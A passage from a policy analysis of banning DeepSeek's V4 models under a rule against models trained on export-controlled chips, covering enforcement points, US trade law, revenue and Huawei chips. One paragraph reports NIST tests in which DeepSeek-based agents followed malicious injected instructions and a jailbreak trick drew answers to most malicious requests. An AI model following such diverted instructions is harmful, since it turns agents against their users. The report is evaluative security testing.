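| Cloud host | A few large companies and dozens of smaller ones | Look at the models they sell | Low for models on sale, high for customers' own uploads |
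| DeepSeek's paid service and app | DeepSeek, two app stores, internet providers | Try to use the service | Low |
| Business user | Possibly tens of thousands of companies | Declarations, audits, tips from employees | High |
| Public buyer | Hundreds of agencies and their contractors | Contract terms, scans of government devices | Moderate |
| Private copy | Anyone with a large enough drive | Search homes and offices | Prohibitive |

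Hugging Face is an obvious place to start because it is an American company and hosts the original files. It could remove DeepSeek's own uploads in minutes, but other users have posted copies. Unsloth, a company that adapts models, has V4-Pro in its own repository. The American chip maker AMD has published a version with many of the weights compressed into a different number format, according to its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* (2026).

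Software can recognize an exact copy by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing even one weight changes the checksum. AMD names the original model on its page, as most people who post derivatives do for now. If a ban gave them a reason to hide the connection, Hugging Face would have to compare the weights. If checking a derivative took an hour, the 6,000 DeepSeek derivatives would take one person about three years. A company or a government could afford that, but the checks would not affect ModelScope, which is in China.

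Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. An order that named only DeepSeek's account would not cover such groups.

Cloud hosts are probably the best point of enforcement. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes the model as "secure and managed by Microsoft". The company therefore knows it is selling V4-Pro, and it controls the servers and bills the customers. It could stop new sales at once. Most businesses would rather rent a model than buy a server with eight H200s, so a ban on commercial hosting would reach many of them without on-site inspections.

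But cloud companies also rent out computers on which customers run their own files. Amazon, for example, let customers import R1 as well as choose it from a catalog. To enforce a ban on those computers, Amazon would have to inspect its customers' private data, which many of them encrypt and which may include models they developed themselves. A government could instead require customers to promise not to run banned models. That would probably stop an insurance company but not someone who already intends to break the rule.

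DeepSeek's own service is the easiest target to identify. A government can order Apple and Google to remove the app and tell banks not to process payments to DeepSeek. It can also have internet providers block the website, though users can get around the block with a virtual private network. These measures don't affect anyone who already has the weights.

Business users are harder to police, partly because a company may not know that it is using DeepSeek. A software supplier can build V4-Flash into a customer service program and sell it under another name. Large companies would probably ask their suppliers for written assurances, as they do about other sanctions, but small companies often have nobody responsible for asking.

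### What US law allows

The United States would face legal obstacles at several of these points. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, do not cover "published" technology and software. Section 734.7 defines these as material made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example by posting it on a public website. V4's weights seem to meet this definition.

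BIS wrote section 734.7 and can change it. The section already excludes some published encryption software and certain computer files for making guns posted online from its exemption. BIS could add the weights of banned models to these exclusions, which would let it stop Microsoft from supplying V4 to customers abroad. Since export law concerns what leaves the country, the government would still need another legal basis to stop Microsoft from supplying the model to customers in the United States.

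The usual basis for restricting imports on security grounds is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress limited these powers through the Berman Amendment, which protects trade in "information or informational materials". A 1994 revision extended the protection to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The law's examples include films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

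It is unclear whether a model's weights are informational material. DeepSeek's supporters could argue that V4 is a file that DeepSeek has published for anyone to read, copy and study. The government could reply that almost nobody reads weights, and that people use them to operate a machine. In the closest precedents, from 2020, federal judges blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions would probably have regulated informational materials indirectly. But TikTok carries videos that people made for one another, which fit the law's list of examples much better than V4's 1.6 trillion weights do.

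The US International Trade Commission can also exclude imported "articles" that involve unfair competition, such as patent infringement, under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. This section already contains a kind of made-with rule, since it covers articles that a foreign factory made using a process patented in the United States, even if the articles themselves contain nothing unlawful.

*ClearCorrect v. ITC*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in November 2015, makes this power hard to use against a download. ClearCorrect sold plastic devices for straightening teeth. Its staff in Pakistan designed digital models of the patient's teeth and sent them to Texas, where the company 3D-printed them to make the devices. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that this infringed its patents, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital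 models. The court ruled two to one that the commission had no authority to do so, because "articles" means material things.

Under this reasoning, someone who carries DeepSeek's V4-Flash into the country on an external drive is importing an article, but someone who downloads the same 160 gigabytes is not. The dissenting judge, Pauline Newman, thought Congress had intended the law to keep up with new forms of trade. The ruling interprets only one statute, which Congress could rewrite to include digital files.

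Rules on the supply chain for information technology give the government a better argument. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions that involve technology from "foreign adversaries", including China, and pose an undue security risk. The rules under this order cover software as well as equipment. In June 2024 the department used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States and, after a transition period, from updating them. It did not penalize people who kept using copies they already had.

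The Kaspersky ban shows that the government can restrict foreign software that people download. But the 2019 order behind the ban relies on the same emergency powers, so the Berman Amendment limits it too. A court might find that the amendment protects a published model even if it doesn't protect an antivirus program. The ban also worked partly because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker, while V4-Pro doesn't need updates.

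Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in April 2024. That law prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app while it remains under Chinese control, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the data TikTok collects about Americans. An insurance company running V4 on its own server sends no data to China, so the government would need a different justification. It could cite the security risk of letting Chinese developers profit from smuggled chips, but a judge might ask how removing a free model from American servers reduces that risk.

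### Existing bans on DeepSeek

Governments have already restricted DeepSeek, though none of the bans described here depends on which chips the company used. On January 30, 2025, ten days after R1's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Italy's app stores the day before the order.

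South Korea's data protection commission got more cooperation. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 and restored them in late April, after revising its privacy policy. This suggests a government has some leverage over a service whose owner wants to keep its customers. In both countries, people could still download the weights.

Other governments limited their bans to public bodies. Taiwan, Australia and several US states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The US defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 goes further by requiring the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems and restricting contractors from using it in their work for the department.

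The October 2026 order bars federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products and services as well as buying them, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the US government cited servers in China and the possibility that China could obtain sensitive data. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of administrative power and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

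Concerns about Chinese servers do not apply to a copy of V4 that runs on an American server, but security weaknesses in a model's weights come with every copy. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports such weaknesses from 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models. Software agents based on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

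Such findings could justify a ban without any evidence about chips. A tester can reproduce them on any computer with enough memory, whereas a made-with rule requires proof of what happened in a data center years earlier. A government that mainly wants to protect its own systems therefore has little need for a made-with rule. But the security findings are a weaker basis for a general ban, because a company can add its own safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, ran its own safety evaluations on R1 and turned on a content filter by default. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, even though the company was selling access to R1 on Azure.

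There is little evidence that existing bans reduced the use of DeepSeek's models. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January, the period in which many of the first bans took effect. The bans covered apps and government devices but not private downloads, so the increase does not show that they failed. DeepSeek's falling share on OpenRouter does not show that they worked either, because competing Chinese models took over much of that share.

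The federal order may have more influence. *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) cites experts who say the order could affect which models software companies and cloud providers choose. A supplier that sells to both the government and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek for everyone than to maintain two versions of its product. The order is less than two months old, so it is too early to measure this effect.

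By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In mid-October there was still no listing and no general ban on Chinese open models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A listing would restrict what American companies can send to DeepSeek, such as chips and software, but it would not in itself prohibit anyone from downloading V4.

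### Whether a rule would push developers to close their weights

Although open release makes a ban harder to enforce, it also helps prove the case for one. If DeepSeek had offered V4 only through its own servers, almost all the public evidence about its chips would be anonymous testimony.

| | Open weights | Closed weights, served from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the chips | Outsiders can examine the weights | Outsiders depend on witnesses, records and intelligence |
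| Enforcing a ban | Hard once copies are circulating | Easier, since there is one service to block |
| What the developer loses | Mostly paid use of its own service | Paid use, which may be its main foreign income |

A developer that used controlled chips therefore has a reason to keep its weights closed. In a hypothetical example, a company expects to earn $100 million a year abroad from a closed model. If it publishes the weights, competition from other hosts will reduce those earnings to $40 million, but the company values wider adoption at $70 million. Open release is worth $110 million to the company, so it publishes.

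Now add a made-with rule that wipes out the company's foreign sales if a government proves its case. Suppose the chance of proof is 90% when the weights are public and 10% when they are not:

- open release: 10% × $40 million + $70 million = $74 million
- closed model: 90% × $100 million = $90 million.

The company now keeps its model closed. This result depends on how much it values adoption, and Chinese developers may value it highly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of China's open models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. If adoption were worth $90 million in the example, the company would still publish its model.

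The company could also publish the weights without the telltale pattern by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or with its own software, at almost no cost. This would lower the chance of proof for an open model toward that for a closed one, so the company would have little reason to give up the benefits of open release. A made-with rule is therefore more likely to make developers hide their chips than close their models. That could change if researchers found a trace that was expensive to remove, such as one that training itself leaves in the weights. Better detection would then reduce the number of open models.

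Developers could also delay publishing a model's weights. A company might sell access to a new model for six months and release the weights only when a better one is ready. Governments and researchers would then get their evidence after the company had made most of its money from the model.

Some governments might welcome a shift to closed models. A closed Chinese model is much easier to keep off American servers, and nobody can remove its safeguards by retraining it. But to use it, foreign customers would have to send their data to the developer, which Italy and the United States objected to in DeepSeek's service. CAISI could test the model only through an account that the developer could monitor or close. Researchers, including those whose work has nothing to do with chips, would lose access to the weights.

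A government could reduce developers' incentive to close their models by treating secrecy as a reason for suspicion. For example, it could require foreign developers of closed models to let an independent laboratory examine their weights before selling access. The laboratory could keep the weights private while running the same search that DePue ran on V4. A developer that refused would lose its paying customers in the countries that adopted the requirement, because blocking one paid service is much more realistic than tracking down copies of a free model.

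## Whether the rule would have changed what DeepSeek did

A ban can cut off DeepSeek's paid service abroad, but not its free weights. Whether the threat of a ban would have led DeepSeek to train on different chips depends on how much that service earns and how good the other chips are.

### How a trade ban is meant to work

Under the ozone treaty's clause, a Korean factory that kept washing circuit boards in CFC-113 risked losing its American and European customers. It could avoid that risk by switching to water. In general, the threat of a ban deters a producer if

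chance of a ban × profit lost to the ban > extra profit from using the controlled input.

The extra profit from using CFC-113 depends on how well the next best input works. If water cleans the boards almost as well, the factory gains little from CFC-113, and even a small chance of a ban will make it switch. If nothing else works, the factory has to weigh the lost market against the whole value of its boards.

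South Korea could also end the threat by joining the treaty, which it did in 1992. China could hardly join an agreement meant to keep advanced chips out of China, so DeepSeek could comply only by training on other hardware.

The sums at stake are smaller too. Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives revenue estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group and company figures for six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. These total about $10.5 billion a year, and a large part of that probably comes from customers in China, whom a foreign ban would not affect.

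### What DeepSeek stood to lose

DeepSeek earns most of its money from its API, an interface through which other companies' software sends text to a model. The companies pay by the token. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that customers who run the weights on their own servers pay DeepSeek nothing. Cloud companies that host the weights under the MIT license also pay it nothing. A ban on V4 would therefore cost DeepSeek its foreign API sales, while Microsoft and its customers would bear much of the remaining cost.

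DeepSeek had almost no such sales to lose when it trained V3. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports that the company took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That puts revenue in 2025, the first full year after V3's release, at about $7 million.

ChinaTalk cites a higher figure, $562,027 a day for R1's API, from an analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025. This was a theoretical figure for what DeepSeek would earn if it charged R1's full price for all its traffic, including free use. A year at that rate would come to $205 million, nearly 30 times the reported revenue.

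Sales grew quickly after V4. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price from $0.87 per million tokens of output to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times, according to 张, in *DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. That is about $83 million a month, compared with an average of $10 million from January to July. Because annualized revenue extrapolates from a short recent period, it could fall as quickly as it rose.

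None of these reports gives the share of revenue from abroad. Suppose it is half, and that foreign API sales have the 82.9% gross margin that 张 reports for the API business as a whole. DeepSeek would then stand to lose

$1 billion × 50% × 82.9% ≈ $415 million a year.

With a 90% chance that a government proves its case, the expected loss is about $370 million a year.

DeepSeek has been spending far more than that. In the same seven months of 2026, it spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), 23 times its revenue, on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. Investors had put $7 billion into its first funding round, and management told them that research would come before short-term profit, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading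 China’s AI Race*, founder Liang Wenfeng had similarly said that cloud services were not the company's main goal and that it lost nothing by publishing its work.

DeepSeek's preparations to list its shares in Shanghai may give foreign governments more leverage. The company would have to grow a great deal to justify its reported valuation of $74 billion. The Low Down published part of a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, in which he described API sales as the fallback that could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it. If it is genuine, foreign customers matter more to DeepSeek now than they did in 2024.

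### The argument over chip controls

A rule against using controlled chips is pointless if developers can do just as well without them. Some commentators drew roughly that conclusion from V3 and R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

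Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, replied in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 came out up to a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged that a model of its lower quality should cost about half as much to train as one of theirs. Together, these estimates imply a training cost of about an eighth of theirs, so by this reasoning V3 was at best on the existing trend. He also argued that companies spend their savings from efficiency on training better models, so their demand for chips keeps rising.

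Amodei thought that DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban and that any H100s must have been smuggled. He did not expect controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. But he thought the most powerful systems would need millions, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide.

Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who write about computing power and AI policy, also defended the controls that month, with more emphasis on timing. They wrote that effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023 and that Chinese companies were still running data centers built before then. They expected the controls to affect a single training run less than companies' other uses of computing power. AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to serve users, and they also need it for experiments and generating training data.

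RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, added that if scarcity led to better ideas, startups with few chips would be ahead of the large American companies. This doesn't fully answer Brookings, since a shortage can lead to useful inventions and still leave a company behind overall. In testimony to Congress, the analyst Gregory Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips are unnecessary.

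Both sides could quote Liang. He said in the 2024 interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money had never been one. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result: twice as much because of their model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Heim and Huang cite this as a compute disadvantage. But Liang attributed the gap to less efficient training, not a smaller stock of chips, and DeepSeek could reduce it through research.

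### How the arguments have held up

Efficiency does not seem to have made controlled chips unnecessary. DeepSeek had as much practice as anyone at working around slower hardware, yet V4's starting values came from Blackwell chips, and it probably trained the model on them too. It would hardly have gone to the trouble of using them if older chips had been just as good.

The claim about old stock explains V3 but not V4, because Blackwell chips were restricted from the start. Supporters of controls can fairly say that DeepSeek may have rented the chips through a gap in the rules, but that gap was open for four years.

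Amodei's expectation about numbers looks weaker. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that, before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would be able to use the equivalent of about a million H100s in overseas data centers by the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. It also cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, that such data centers supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. If both figures are right, these companies' total AI computing power is more than three million H100 equivalents.

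Smuggling may have reached the order of a million chips, a number Amodei had thought might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, that is at least 750,000 chips.

Heim and Huang's point about serving users fits the little that is known about DeepSeek in 2026. The company introduced higher prices for peak hours, and buyers like DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, as Kok and colleagues report. A chip shortage would explain the peak pricing, though DeepSeek also had reason to increase its revenue before selling shares. Heim and Huang's concern about training runs of 100,000 chips remains untested for DeepSeek, since the best estimate for V4-Pro is only 2,000 to 2,500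 chips.

In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang also says that China lags in later training mainly because it lacks high-quality labeled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can fix this shortage. If so, more chips alone would not close the gap.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that export controls encouraged China to develop chips that could compete with Nvidia's, China Money Network reports. But China kept trying to replace Nvidia even after Washington allowed sales of the H200 in 2026. Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s and urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China even though it had some US licenses. Huang could answer that the change came too late, after several years of controls had convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

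### What the gap between models can show

*How far behind is open-source AI?* compares scores on a widely used index and puts V4-Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score. That is a small gap after three and a half years of chip controls. If the controls work, one might expect Chinese models to fall further behind.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests, however. The Commerce Department's testers put V4-Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

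Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is equally uncertain. The gap in index scores was widest around V3, at nearly ten months, and has shrunk since. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1, which DeepSeek released less than a month after V3.

Even an exact figure would not show the effect of controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, and Chinese companies might have caught up. American companies also keep some of their best models private, as Heim and Huang note, so a comparison with public models understates their lead. The gap also depends on more than chips. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, American developers are cracking down on tactics that Chinese companies have long used to build their models, including distillation from American ones. A small gap may therefore partly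 reflect access to American models.

### The first weeks of the remote access rule

The November 2026 rule is a more direct test, since it could cut off much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Companies expected the rule, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described their rush for chip capacity four days before BIS announced it.

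Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that with reduced access, a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect its data center expansion abroad, though it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

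Moonshot gave a more specific estimate. It usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A simple calculation helps to judge this. If development time depends only on computing power, a company that loses a share *s* of its computing power needs

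1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as long for the same work. At the 30% estimated for Chinese companies as a whole, six months becomes about eight and a half. For the interval to double, Moonshot would have to lose half its computing power. That is plausible for a startup that rents heavily, but development also depends on people, data and ideas, which the formula leaves out.

These reports show that companies expect the rule to hurt, and the paused loan and suspended deliveries show that some suppliers were already acting on it. None of this yet shows that progress has slowed. The grace period for existing data centers has not ended, and any model released this winter will have completed most of its training before the rule. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the rule's effects to investors, who will blame them less for a late model if the US government caused the delay. Wang's 30% is one analyst's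 estimate, and it does not measure DeepSeek's own share.

### Could DeepSeek switch to Huawei's chips?

The most likely alternative to Nvidia's chips is Ascend, a line of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, after encouragement from Chinese authorities, but could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on running the finished model, which is easier because a fault interrupts some answers rather than weeks of work.

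DeepSeek followed the same division of labor before V4's release, at least in public. It gave Huawei access to the model several weeks early but gave none to Nvidia or AMD, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, which cites Reuters. Chipmakers use early access to make a model run well on their hardware, so giving it to Huawei is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted customers to run V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but not that it trained V4 on them.

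By mid-2026 Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its newest chips, the Ascend 950, to DeepSeek, according to the leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting, as ChinaTalk reads them. Epoch AI puts the chip at roughly half the performance of an H100. If DeepSeek could run all 16,000 at 35% of their peak speed, pre-training V4-Pro would take

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (16,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 3.5 million seconds ≈ 40 days.

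At half that efficiency it would take 80 days. DeepSeek would therefore have enough chips to train a model of V4-Pro's size on Ascend, provided it could spare them from serving customers. The obstacle would be getting thousands of them to work together reliably for weeks. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained without Nvidia chips, suggests that Chinese developers can now do this.

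Huawei's limited chip supply makes larger models and wider use harder to support. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged next to the processor, which Chinese companies cannot yet make enough of. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, so Huawei cannot easily order more chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

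In the leaked minutes, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry, and that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The second remark matters more for a made-with rule. If he said this, DeepSeek had an alternative for at least some of its work and preferred restricted chips anyway. However, the remark is unverified and doesn't specify which chips DeepSeek could acquire or how.

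The revenue estimate allows a rough comparison for a model like V4. Pre-training V4-Pro took an estimated 3.4 million GPU hours, or $17 million at an assumed $5 an hour. Even if Ascend tripled the cost, switching would add only $34 million. Avoiding an expected loss of $370 million a year would easily justify that, but it would not justify a failed run that left DeepSeek without a competitive model, because the company would then lose its Chinese customers as well. The decision would be closer now, but in 2025, with about $7 million in revenue and a failed attempt on Ascend, DeepSeek would very probably have used Nvidia chips whatever foreign governments threatened.

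### When Huawei's chips count as American

The ban gives DeepSeek a reason to switch chips only if the rule doesn't also cover the new ones. It is less clear than it seems that the rule excludes Ascend chips.

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to sell, transfer, finance or use an item if they know that someone has violated the export regulations in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software or technology, or that a factory had probably made them with equipment based on American software or technology. The foreign direct product rule would then have required someone to get a US license during production or delivery, and presumably no one had. BIS therefore warned that anyone who used the chips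 without its permission risked penalties, even in China.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risk. The guidance created a presumption, which a company could in principle rebut by showing how a chip was made.

The American connection is well documented for some chips. According to RAND, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei. The guidance does not name the Ascend 950, but the same reasoning would apply if SMIC makes it with American equipment.

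An origin reading based on this reasoning would cover a model trained on Ascend. It would also largely defeat the rule's purpose, because if DeepSeek loses its foreign customers whether it trains on a B200 or an Ascend 910C, it may as well use the B200. The equivalent under the ozone treaty would be a ban on circuit boards washed in water because an American company had built the pump.

The other readings have a milder form of the problem. The US control list defines AI chips by their performance, so a type reading based on it might include the more powerful Ascend chips. Under the breach reading, a government could use BIS's presumption to argue that Huawei's chips had reached DeepSeek unlawfully. To keep the incentive to switch, a made-with rule would need to exempt Chinese-made chips explicitly. Members of the agreement would then be steering orders toward Huawei, the outcome Nvidia warns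 about. As long as Huawei cannot meet existing demand, the extra orders would probably increase its output only slowly.

### What a rule on models would add

| | Chip controls | Remote access rule | Made-with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Exporters and resellers | Chip suppliers and data centers | App stores, hosts and other importers |
| What a government has to establish | Where the chips went | Who the customer is and how much it uses | Which chips trained the model |
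| Effect on DeepSeek | Fewer and more expensive chips | Less computing power to rent | Lower sales abroad |
| Main gap | Smuggling | Chips already in China, hidden customers | Free weights, sales within China |

Controls on chips and on remote access apply before a developer trains a model, and they work even on a company with no foreign customers. If DeepSeek rented about 2,250 Blackwell chips to train V4-Pro, it used roughly seven times the November rule's threshold. If the rule had been in force, the data center would have needed a license. BIS could have refused the license without predicting how good the model would be or tracing its weights afterward.

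A made-with rule would therefore add little for rented chips now that the remote access rule exists. It might catch a customer that hid its headquarters or split its work among unconnected data centers, but only after the model was finished.

A made-with rule could add more for chips that smugglers have already brought into China. An export control makes such chips harder to replace but doesn't make them less useful once they are in an Inner Mongolian data center. A made-with rule would make them worth less to any company that wanted to sell the resulting models abroad. If DeepSeek paid $40,000 for each of 2,250 smuggled Blackwell chips, they cost $90 million. A ban that took away $415 million a year would then make them a poor investment, as long as DeepSeek had another way to train the model.

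The threat would work only if DeepSeek expected a government to prove that the company had used the chips and, under the breach reading, that someone had smuggled them.
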